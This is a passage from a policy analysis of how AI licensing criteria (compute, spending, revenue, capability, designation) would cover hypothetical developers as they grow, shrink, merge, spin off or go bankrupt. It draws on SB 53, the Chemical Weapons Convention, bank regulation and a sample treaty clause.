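An authority may decide this year that a firm needs a license, and the firm may fail or merge before a panel hears its appeal. The rules therefore have to specify how long a fact about an organization can be used to decide whether they cover it.

A developer that trains a model above a fixed compute threshold stays above it for as long as the organization exists, because it will always have trained that model. Under most rules that use revenue or spending, those figures count for about a year. A threshold set relative to the leading developer can stop covering a firm that hasn't changed, because the leader has trained a larger model.

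Firm F trained its only large model two years ago and has shrunk since. We assume that SB 53 applied throughout and that F had revenue of $0.6 billion in the year before it trained the model. The table shows F over five years. Year 3 is the present, and we assume that nothing changes in years 4 and 5.

| Year | Revenue | AI research spending | Frontier developer under SB 53 | Large frontier developer under SB 53 | Over $1 billion in research last year or this year |
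|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trains the model) | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | Yes | No | No |

In year 3, F must still report critical safety incidents, but it no longer has to publish and follow a safety framework, which would cover protection against theft. F still has the model it had in year 1, but much less money to guard it.

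If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, F would stay covered until a developer used more than 3×10^27 operations in a single run. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the average size of models over the past decade. If the largest run grew at that rate from A's 4×10^26 operations, F would stop being covered in about 16 months.

### Firms that grow within a year

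A test based on the previous year's figures can miss a new developer's first large model. Suppose a startup raises $3 billion in February and rents 50,000 chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second. It starts training on April 1 and reaches 2×10^26 operations in late July. It earned and spent almost nothing the year before, so the test would not cover it until the following January, five months after the run ended.

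Elon Musk founded xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in 2023 (Fortune, 2026). The company built its first large data center in 122 days and released Grok 3 in February 2025. *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* (Asplund, 2026) puts its 2024 revenue at about $100 million, a fifth of SB 53's threshold. Had SB 53 existed then, its rule on affiliates would probably have made xAI a large developer anyway, because Musk also controlled the social network X, which earned far more from advertising. A startup with the same engineers but no such affiliate would have been exempt from the heavier duties.

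American securities law has a similar delay. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, lists $51 billion in cash and classes the company as a "non-accelerated filer", a category made up mostly of small companies. This is probably because a company must file public reports for a year before it can enter the higher categories, and SpaceX first sold shares to the public in 2026. The delay does little harm in securities law because investors still get the reports, only later. Under a licensing rule, a year's delay could let a developer train a frontier model without permission.

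If a treaty counted planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion clause does, it would cover the startup as soon as the company's budget for the year passed $1 billion. Requiring notice before training would also work if the notice came early enough. The startup's chips cost $2.4 million a day to rent, so a 90-day review that began when they were ready to use would waste $216 million. A treaty should start the review when a developer approves the budget or signs the contract for the chips, so that the review ends before the rent begins.

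The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses both past and expected activity to decide which plant sites a state must declare. Its Schedule 2 lists chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them, but that industry also uses in modest amounts. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state to declare a site if a plant there produced, processed or consumed more than a set amount of such a chemical in any of the previous three calendar years, or is expected to in the next one. The amount is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. Inspections start at ten times those amounts.

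States must declare expected activity at least 60 days before the year begins. If a plant later plans additional activity, the state must declare it at least five days before the work starts. Five days is enough notice for a declaration, because nobody has to approve it, but a licensing authority would need much longer to reach a decision.

With the same three-year look-back, a $1 billion spending trigger would cover F through year 4 instead of year 2, because the $1.5 billion it spent in year 1 would still count. The convention looks back further for more dangerous chemicals. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, only the previous year and the next one count toward whether a plant can be inspected, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. A state must also declare every plant that has made a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons at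 any time since January 1, 1946. An AI treaty could similarly look back three years for spending and without limit for the largest training runs.

The chemical rule counts what a plant produces, processes or consumes, so a site that only stores a chemical is eventually no longer covered. Inspectors consider stored quantities when deciding how often to visit a declared site, but a state does not have to declare a site for storage alone. This gap would matter more for AI, because a model is a file that its owner can store for years, copy in hours and use at any time.

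### How firms respond to size rules

A threshold also changes how firms near it behave. In France, many labor laws apply once a company has 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff, among other duties.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen measured the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using tax records from 1995 to 2007 that cover about 2.2 million firms a year. Their main estimates use the roughly 200,000 manufacturers. In most economies the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, so a break at 50 employees shows how firms respond to the laws. Firms cluster just below 50 employees, and their number drops sharply between 49 and 50. There are also fewer large firms than a smooth decline would produce.

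Garicano and colleagues calculated from the size of the break that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on their model of the French economy, but the drop at 50 employees is visible in a simple count of firms. The drop is fainter in a second set of records based on individual workers, so some companies may have changed how they counted employees rather than how many they had.

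Banks are a closer comparison because they are few and have large finance departments. The score that decides whether a bank joins the global list of systemically important banks depends mostly on its balance sheet on the last day of its financial year. In the version that applied until 2021, year-end figures made up nearly 87 percent of the score. A bank can therefore lower its score by closing some positions in December.

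Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly scores for 166 banks in the European Union from 2014 to 2020. At year-end, the scores of banks on the global list fell by nearly 20 basis points on average, and some fell by more than 70. The threshold for joining the list is 130 basis points. Without these dips, up to three more banks would have been on the list in at least one year, and ten others would have had to hold more capital.

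Banks also shrink in December for other reasons, such as taxes and customers who want cash. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) separates these causes from attempts to lower capital requirements, which rise in steps. A small cut lowers the requirement for a bank just above a step but not for a bank far from one. Among 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022, the two groups behaved much alike until the scoring rule took effect in 2016, after which the banks near a step cut their year-end derivatives much more than the others.

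On this evidence, the rule caused about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or €30 trillion in face value, even though derivatives make up less than 7 percent of a bank's score. Naylor and colleagues are less sure about repos, a kind of short-term secured loan. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, has questioned the evidence that banks shrink on purpose. But its members would benefit from lower capital requirements, and the comparison of similar banks before and after 2016 is hard to explain another way.

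Some of this applies to AI, though ten companies are too few for a chart to show clustering below the threshold. The French laws add a cost for each worker, which makes even large firms somewhat smaller. A license would mostly add a fixed cost, and in the model that Garicano and colleagues use, a fixed cost makes firms cluster below the threshold without shrinking those far above it. Firm A would not cut a 4×10^26-operation run by three quarters to avoid paperwork, but a developer that had planned a run of 1.1×10^26 operations might well stop at 9.9×10^25, because a tenth less compute would hardly weaken its model.

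Using less compute is welcome if it reduces the danger, but harmful if the developer makes up the difference with something the rule doesn't count, such as data from another firm's model.

How easily a firm can game a trigger also depends on how the rule measures time. A developer can't temporarily undo a training run, but it can delay a payment. One that spends $1.1 billion a year on research could pay a $150 million chip bill on January 2 instead of December 30 and stay below $1 billion for the year. Counting over a longer or rolling period makes this less useful. When American regulators moved from quarter-end figures to quarterly averages for some bank ratios in the 1980s, much of the window dressing disappeared, according to research that Garcia and colleagues cite. AI developers would gain much less from moving a payment under the FRONTIER Act, whose totals cover 36 months and change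 every month.

### Exit thresholds and waiting periods

If firms enter and leave licensing at the same threshold, a firm near it may keep changing status. Suppose a developer spends $1.05 billion on research one year, then $0.95 billion, $1.02 billion and $0.9 billion. With a single threshold of $1 billion in annual spending, it would need a license in the first and third years but not in the second or fourth. A lower exit threshold prevents this. If coverage ended only when spending fell below $800 million, the developer would need a license in all four years.

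The US Securities and Exchange Commission sets a lower threshold for leaving a category of public company than for entering it. Under the rules it adopted in 2020, a company becomes a large accelerated filer, with the earliest deadlines for its reports, when outside investors hold at least $700 million of its shares. It leaves the category only when that value falls below $560 million. For the next category down, the entry threshold is $75 million and the exit threshold is $60 million. Each exit threshold is 80 percent of the entry threshold, so a company that has just entered a category does not leave it after an ordinary fall in its share price.

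The EU's Digital Services Act uses a waiting period instead. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission must end a platform's designation once it has stayed below that number for an uninterrupted year. The duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the company. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, under this rule.

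A developer license could use both methods. For example, coverage might end only after two full years below 80 percent of the threshold. This rule might keep some firms covered longer than necessary, but the extra fees and reports are a fairly small burden compared with the risk that a firm released too early starts a large training run without permission.

But exit thresholds and waiting periods are meant for firms that hover near the licensing threshold. F's research spending has fallen by 93 percent and probably won't recover. Under any reasonable version of these rules, F will no longer need a license within a few years, but it will still have the model.

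### A duty that lasts as long as the weights

A treaty could tie some duties to a model's weights, the parameters that training has adjusted. Whoever has the weights can run the model. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

The case for such a duty is that the danger from theft doesn't fall with the owner's revenue. It may even rise, since a shrinking company lays off security staff and gives the remaining employees reasons to look for money elsewhere. The owner can also strengthen an old model with new training methods, or sell it. SB 53 partly reflects this point. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the text on CounselStack, covers a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. But the definition is limited to frontier developers, and a company that had never trained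 a large model could buy F's weights and store them without being one.

Nuclear law offers a precedent for a duty that depends on what an operator still has, because a power plant stays under the Convention on Nuclear Safety until its operator has removed the fuel. Such a duty is harder to verify for AI models because inspectors can count fuel rods but not copies of a file. F could delete the weights in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere. Encryption would help a little if F had stored the model only in encrypted form, with the key in a tamper-resistant device, because an inspector could watch F destroy the device. But this wouldn't rule out copies F had made earlier.

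Another objection is that if having a dangerous model were enough to require a license, millions of people might need one. Cloud companies store other firms' models, some customers run a developer's model on their own machines, and anybody can download an open one. The requirement would have to exclude published weights, but then a firm could escape it by publishing its model, which is the worst outcome for security. The treaty would therefore also have to prohibit covered firms from releasing a dangerous model without approval.

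The best argument against a permanent duty to guard a model is that models become outdated. Other developers can now match F's model cheaply, and guarding it is pointless if a thief can download an equally good one.

On balance, a limited duty seems justified. F is hardly developing anything, so it doesn't need the full license, but it should have to secure the weights, report a theft, and ask before it sells them or trains them further. The duty could end when a regulator finds that the model, after some training with current methods, no longer passes the treaty's capability test, or that an equally capable model is freely available. Open models trail closed ones by so little that F might already be free of the duty. If the treaty slowed the release of dangerous open models, the duty would last longer for everyone.

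### Mergers

A merger combines two firms' spending and revenue but not their largest training runs. Suppose two developers each spend $600 million a year on research and have each trained a model with 7×10^25 operations. Together they spend $1.2 billion, so a $1 billion trigger covers the merged company. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations does not cover it, because its largest run is still 7×10^25, although the company could now pay for a much larger run. A capability test would be applied to the better of the two models, so the result would stay the same until the combined staff trained another.

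The legal form of a deal can matter as much as its size. If firm D, the retailer, buys F's shares and keeps it as a subsidiary, F is still a frontier developer under SB 53. F also becomes a large frontier developer again because D's $80 billion in revenue now counts, though the law doesn't settle whether that happens immediately or the following January. If D instead buys only the model and F closes, D would have the same weights on the same servers but none of F's duties, because D has never trained a frontier model. A treaty can prevent this by counting the seller's training history as the buyer's when a covered model is sold.

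A merged company's revenue can be a poor measure of its AI business, as SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows. The deal, announced on February 2, 2026, valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In the investor Tunguz's summary of the prospectus that SpaceX later filed, the combined business had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, of which satellite internet and rocket launches brought in $15.5 billion. The remaining $3.2 billion came from a segment called AI, which includes advertising on X.

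Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that that segment's quarterly revenue has since nearly tripled to $7.6 billion. Part of the increase came from leasing computers to other companies and from buying Cursor, which makes the coding model Composer 2. SpaceX could earn more AI revenue by leasing out more chips while training fewer models of its own.

Because Musk already controlled both companies, a test that adds up affiliates would probably have treated them as one group before the merger. Most mergers combine companies with different owners, and a licensing authority needs a chance to object to those. It could borrow a rule from American nuclear law, under which nobody may transfer control of a reactor license, even indirectly by buying the company that holds it, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. Under a similar clause,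 SpaceX would have needed approval to take over xAI's license, and would need it again if it combined with Tesla, which SpaceX says it is evaluating.

### Research teams that leave

A spin-off can move the people who built a firm's record into a new company that doesn't have that record. Suppose A moves 200 researchers and a copy of its training code into a new company, G, and distributes G's shares to A's shareholders. If no single shareholder controls both companies, they are no longer affiliates. G has $900 million to spend in its first year and plans a run of 8×10^25 operations. If training methods become six times as efficient over that year, the run will produce a model at least as good as A's best model today.

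G would not need a license under a compute threshold of 10^26, a spending threshold of $1 billion or any revenue threshold, and it has no model to test. A, which has lost the team, would still need one. Only a lower compute threshold, such as 10^25 or a tenth of A's largest run, would cover G.

A successor clause would fix this. The treaty could provide that any organization that receives a covered developer's weights, its training code or most of one of its research teams, in one deal or several connected ones, takes on that developer's status for three years. G would then need a license from its first day.

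The clause works less well when people resign, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. A rule that attached a license duty to every researcher who changed jobs would be unfair and hard to enforce, so the treaty would have to rely on notice of large planned training runs and on the authority's power to name a firm. In August 2024 Google hired the two founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and some of its researchers, and took a non-exclusive license to its technology. Character.AI did not change owners, so a rule limited to mergers would not have applied. There would also have been a dispute over whether enough researchers had left to count as "most of a research team".

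### Bankruptcy

The sale of Character.AI was also one of the first large bankruptcy sales of an AI company. The company's chatbots play fictional characters. It was not a frontier developer, and there is no sign that it trained a model with anything close to 10^26 operations. But the sale shows how quickly a failed company's models can pass to a buyer with no track record.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was formed on November 13. The next day, Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the app and its users' data, at $10 million. The judge accepted the choice only on condition that Character.AI reveal the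 bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for assets that include a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the technology. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month, 80 days after it filed for bankruptcy.

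Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI's platform, mainly to protect users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract the company offered bidders contained none of them and transferred the assets "as is". Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order. The final deal does exclude the accounts of users under 18. The states had to negotiate and litigate over these conditions because no law already imposed them on every buyer.

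If F goes bankrupt, a similar new company might buy its model. With no revenue, research budget or training runs, the buyer wouldn't need a license under any of those triggers. Counting its affiliates would change that only if its backers are large enough. A sale "free and clear" removes old claims on the assets, such as a lender's, but it doesn't exempt the buyer from laws on how the assets may be used. A duty attached to the weights would therefore bind the buyer, but a duty based on F's history might not pass to it.

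In the Character.AI case, bids were due on November 24 and the auction took place a week later, so a regulator that waited for the winner's name would have had only days to investigate the buyer. A treaty could require bidders for a covered model to get approval before they bid. It could also restrict where the model may be sent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members transfer Schedule 2 chemicals only to other members, and the same rule for model weights would stop a bankruptcy court from sending a dangerous model to a country outside the treaty.

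There may also be no buyer, in which case the weights stay on rented servers that nobody is paying for. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem involving toxic waste in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), ruling that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon contaminated property in violation of state laws that protect public health. A treaty could require each country to apply the same principle to dangerous models and to appoint a custodian to secure or delete them. Developers could cover the cost with a deposit when they get the license, much as nuclear operators set aside money for closing their plants.

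The table compares how the criteria respond to each kind of change, without the extra clauses on successors and custody.

| Criterion | Growth | Shrinkage | Merger | Failure and sale of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, fixed threshold | Covers a new firm in time if planned runs count | Never ends | Runs don't add up | Buyer not covered |
| Largest run, relative threshold | Covers a new firm in time if planned runs count | Ends when the record rises far enough | Runs don't add up | Buyer not covered |
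| Yearly research spending | Covers a new firm in time only if planned spending counts | Ends after about a year, or three with a longer look-back | Budgets add up | Buyer covered only if it spends enough itself |
| Last year's revenue | Too late for a new firm's first model | Ends after about a year | Revenue adds up, including sales unrelated to AI | New buyer has none |
| Capability of models produced | Too late for the first model unless forecasts count | Lasts under an absolute test, ends under a relative one | The better model counts | Buyer not covered, because it did not produce the model |
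| Designation by name | As early as the authority learns of the firm | Lasts until the authority removes the name | New company may need a new decision | Buyer needs a new decision |
| Having dangerous weights | Too late for the first model | Lasts as long as the weights are dangerous | Passes to the merged company | Passes to the buyer |

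## Combining criteria in treaty text

No single criterion covers the right organizations as they grow, shrink, merge or fail, so a treaty would probably combine several. It could require a license only from organizations that meet every condition (a conjunctive test) or from any that meet at least one (a disjunctive test). Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both forms but leave the choice to legislators. A treaty could also set tiers, requiring registration above a low threshold and the full license above a higher one.

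A rule that covers only developers meeting every criterion misses more of those that should need a license than a rule that covers any developer meeting one, but it also wrongly covers fewer. Suppose 10 developers should need a license and 100 should not, and each of two tests covers 8 of the 10 and wrongly covers 10 of the 100. If the tests' errors are independent, a rule that requires meeting both covers on average 6.4 of the 10 and 1 of the 100, while a rule that requires meeting either covers 9.6 and 19. The second rule is then better if missing a developer that should need a license does more than about six times as much harm as requiring an unnecessary license (18 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 5.6). In practice, the two rules would differ less, because developers that spend a lot also train large models, so the tests tend to make the same errors.

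### Every condition, any condition, or tiers

American texts mostly require a developer to meet every condition. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers above both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, covers developers that have started or finished a run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A run of that size costs $140 million, so any developer that does one this year also meets the spending condition. The spending condition therefore works as an exit rule, mostly removing developers like F, whose large run is in the past.

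A Michigan bill uses spending instead of compute. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it applies to anyone who spent at least $100 million over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model. D would probably meet both conditions, since it spends $300 million a year on AI research and its largest run would cost about $28 million.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, supports letting any one condition suffice. It uses a single twelve-month threshold but acknowledges that any single threshold has problems. To cover dangerous specialized systems as well, it suggests several thresholds, each sufficient on its own, with one for general capabilities and others for particular risks. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on how to define frontier AI, describe a related choice. A law can start with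 a narrow definition and use extra criteria to bring in more models, or it can start with a broad one and let companies show why they should be exempt. For a license, starting broad makes harmless developers file an application, but it avoids leaving a dangerous developer unlicensed until someone adds it to the definition.

Tiered duties can resolve some disputes over where to set a threshold. In their part of *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo observe that debates about scope often stall over whether a threshold overburdens some class of company, and they recommend giving that class lighter duties instead of changing the threshold. *More on SB 53* objects that thresholds create cliff effects, because a company that barely crosses one takes on the full burden. Two tiers make the increase at each threshold smaller, but negotiators then have to agree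 on two thresholds.

Registration also lets the authority see which organizations are approaching the upper threshold. Toner and Fist thought a registry could be a "seed crystal" around which a government builds expertise, and considered licenses for training too difficult to introduce at the time. The recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November 2026 would in effect add a bottom tier for every AI company.

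### The test firms under six rules

The table applies six rules to the test firms. Of these firms, a license aimed at the frontier ought to cover A, B and C.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run over 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Training run over 10^26 and revenue over $500 million | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Training run over 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
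| Research spending over $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Revenue over $500 million | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model at the frontier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |

Three firms have done a training run over 10^26 operations, but adding the revenue condition leaves only A. F drops out because its sales have collapsed, which is defensible. C drops out because it has no customers, although its model is as good as A's. SB 53 uses this combined test to define a large developer, so a treaty that copied it would require only one of the three firms at the frontier to hold a license.

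Revenue alone covers as many firms as research spending does, but it includes the retailer and leaves out C. A government that checked only whether a rule covered a manageable number of firms would see no difference between the two criteria.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 brings in B, whose efficient methods kept it below the higher threshold, but it also brings in D. Only a threshold between 2×10^25 and 7×10^25 would include B and exclude D, and a number that separates these two firms today might not separate the next pair.

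The research spending test matches the target exactly, but the example makes it look better than it is, because B and C spend two or three times the threshold and all six firms have readable accounts, which a ministry might not have. The spending test also misses E, and the capability test covers E only if it allows some margin below the leaders.

F appears only under the two compute-only rules, because a past training run is the only fact in the table that stays true over time. F doesn't need the license if the treaty separately requires organizations to guard old models.

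### Lists that other states can trust

Under a treaty, each state would tell the others which of its organizations hold licenses. Rivals can investigate the organizations listed, so omissions are the greater danger. This favors requiring a license when a firm meets any one of the conditions, rather than all of them. If a firm must meet them all, its government can leave it off the list by misreporting one, for instance by treating a friendly reseller's income as separate from the firm's. If any one is enough, the government must also hide the firm's training run and research budget.

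Countries don't yet agree on what they would list. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that countries and American states disagree on scope and key definitions, and that such details have often obstructed legislation.

They also have few ways to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods of monitoring chips and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. The EU's law and the American executive order of 2023 both relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves.

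Electricity is easier to observe. Utilities already meter it, and infrared imaging can reveal a large undeclared data center by its heat. Suppose a foreign government sees a site that draws 40 megawatts for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, the site could hold about 28,600 chips. If each performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the total is:

28,600 × 4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 10^26 operations

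This is the maximum for chips of that kind, and newer chips would raise it. The site may instead have served customers or modeled the climate, and Ansari notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for AI training. Still, a country whose sites all draw far less power is unlikely to have done such a run at any single one. For a threshold of 10^25, the same calculation gives a site of only 4 megawatts, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary data centers. A low compute threshold therefore covers more developers but gives outsiders less assurance.

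Inspectors can learn more if cloud companies cooperate. Billing records show how many chip-hours a customer used, and software has identified AI training from power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Meters built into chips could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread, so a treaty signed now might have to operate without them for five and a half to eight years.

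| Criterion | What a second state can check from outside | What it needs access for |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | A ceiling, from chips and power | The actual number of operations, from training logs |
| Research spending | Chip purchases and public companies' filings | Private accounts, and logs that separate research from serving customers |
| Revenue | Public companies' filings | Private companies' accounts and ownership records |
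| Capability | Any released model | Unreleased models |
| Designation | The published reasons | The evidence, which may be secret |

If C were a secret laboratory inside a defense ministry, outsiders could see only its chips and electricity use. The treaty should state that public and military bodies need licenses, and should value their computing at a fixed price per chip-hour rather than at what the ministry paid.

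Military laboratories would probably be the hardest part of an AI treaty to negotiate. Governments have accepted international scrutiny of their military work in some fields and refused it in others. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to its members' armed forces, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognized nuclear powers to open their weapons programs to inspectors. As a compromise, the home regulator could inspect a military AI laboratory in full, while foreign inspectors would see only its chips, power use and total research hours. Ansari recommends that equipment recording such figures make tampering evident, as the IAEA's does, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic.

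A fixed price per chip-hour also reduces the currency problem, because exchange rates then affect only salaries, data and other costs. Epoch AI estimates that computing made up at least 59 percent of Anthropic's research spending in 2025, so exchange rates would not affect most of a similar firm's total.

### Who may change the numbers

Every number in such a rule will go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metrics as well as their values.

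Under SB 53, only the legislature has that power. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed this provision to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Department of Technology conducts a yearly review but can only recommend changes.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets goals for the department's review that the current definitions don't meet. "Frontier developer" should apply to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those who are also well-resourced. B and C meet both descriptions, but the current thresholds exclude B and put C in the lower tier. F is no longer at the frontier but still counts as a frontier developer. The department must also align its proposals with any federal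 definition, as far as the law's purposes allow.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The study's priorities are better evaluation of models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. Its summary proposes no new compute or revenue threshold.

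Automated research also matters for definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a more efficient architecture and its developer uses that architecture to train a model below the compute threshold. A rule about models would need to specify whether the new model is covered because the old one was. Licensing the developer avoids this question as long as the same organization trains both models.

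The European Parliament and the EU's member governments have three months to block a delegated act that changes the AI Act's threshold, and either can extend this period by another three. The Act sets no formula for updates. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Anthropic wants the threshold in American law lowered from 10^26 to 10^25.

ARI would have an American regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation similarly wants a federal technical body to write such a definition and keep it current. American courts might resist a regulator that went far beyond the statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites both the decline in judicial deference to agencies' readings of the law and the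 major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great importance.

A treaty is harder to change than a statute, but the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to separate the technical parts. To amend the convention itself, a majority of all members must vote in favor with none against, and everyone who voted in favor must then ratify the amendment. For administrative or technical changes to its annexes, the procedure is:

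1. A member sends a proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If anyone objects, the full Conference of members decides.
4. The change normally binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval, with no need for ratification.

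Even without an objection, this can take about a year. The first additions to the convention's lists of chemicals, which included the Novichok nerve agents, took longer. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made their proposal in October 2018, the Conference approved it in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute threshold would loosen about twentyfold in those 20 months. If an AI treaty allowed 30 days each for the recommendation, objections and entry into force, the threshold would loosen only about 1.6-fold during the process.

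States might object that a number which decides who needs a license isn't merely technical. The treaty could classify it as technical in advance and limit how far it may move, for instance to a factor of ten in any year. Arnold and Bernardo list the usual fears about such powers as unpredictable changes, overreach and regulators who lack expertise. A cap on changes addresses the first two, but the treaty would still need to provide funding for qualified staff. Each state would also need a national law that automatically adopts the annex's current numbers, or its parliament would have to act whenever they change.

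### A sample clause

A treaty could combine the criteria as follows:

> 1. An organization, whether public or private, civil or military, must hold a license before it and its affiliates together (a) spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development in a calendar year, counting each H100-hour of computing as $2 regardless of who owns the chips; or (b) train a model with more than 10^26 operations.
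>
> 2. An organization must register before it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, and must report the results of the tests in the Technical Annex.
>
> 3. The Secretariat may designate any other organization that has produced, or is likely to produce, a model near the frontier, and must publish its reasons. A designated organization must hold a license. A designation takes effect at once and lapses if two thirds of the Council vote against it within 30 days.
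>
> 4. The duty to hold a license ends when the organization has stayed below 80 percent of both numbers in paragraph 1 for two full calendar years and no designation is in force. Duties to guard stored models continue.
>
> 5. The numbers in this article are part of the Technical Annex, and members may change them by its procedure.

A, B and C would need licenses because of their spending. A and C would also need them because of their training runs. D would only have to register. E would need a license once the Secretariat named it. If the treaty had been in force when F trained its model, F would have needed a license from then until the end of this year, and afterwards would only have to guard the model.

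| Part | Failure it guards against | Objection it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | B reaches the frontier without a run over 10^26 | Auditors and companies will dispute what counts as AI research |
| Compute | A developer spends $300 million, most of it on one enormous run | Better algorithms will soon make 10^26 too high |
| Registration | The authority hears of a developer only after it passes the upper line | D and other harmless firms have to test models and file reports |
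| Designation | E never passes any number | Governments will bargain over names, and "near the frontier" is vague |
| Delayed exit | A firm cuts its spending for one year to escape the license | F keeps paying for a license it hardly uses |
| Technical Annex | The numbers stay fixed while training methods improve | Officials could extend the treaty to firms that no parliament meant to cover |

The most troubling of these objections is that "near the frontier" is vague, because whether a named firm may continue its work depends on the phrase. The annex could define it as a capability score within a set distance of the leader's. That would limit the Secretariat's discretion, but a firm could dispute the margin of error, and an untrained model has no score. Covering E seems to require some judgment.

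The compute numbers would also need accounting rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes an industry method that leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model when counting the compute for a distilled model. Because developers often have several nearly identical models, it also suggests regulating developers or families of models to avoid redundant duties. The sample clause avoids them by licensing the organization once.

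The clause still has gaps. The spin-off G, with $900 million to spend and a planned run of 8×10^25 operations, would have to register but would not need a license unless the Secretariat designated it or the treaty had a successor clause.

### The case for one number

This clause arguably has too many parts. The strongest alternative is to require a license for any training run over 10^25 operations, with no other criteria. In the table, that rule covers A, B and C and misses only E. It also requires two unnecessary licenses, one for a retailer that can easily afford it and one for a shrinking firm that still has a powerful model. Developers can calculate the number of operations before they start training, and officials have no discretion over which firms to name.

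Negotiators would also have to agree on only one figure instead of half a dozen, and they would not have to define AI research. Arnold and Bernardo compare thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than 66. A crude rule that rival states sign this year could prevent more harm than a precise one they are still negotiating in 2029.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit was simple, but the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, largely because of disputes over how to verify the size of an explosion. A compute threshold could also be hard to verify, especially one as low as 10^25 FLOP, since a site drawing 4 megawatts can reach it and is hard to notice from abroad.

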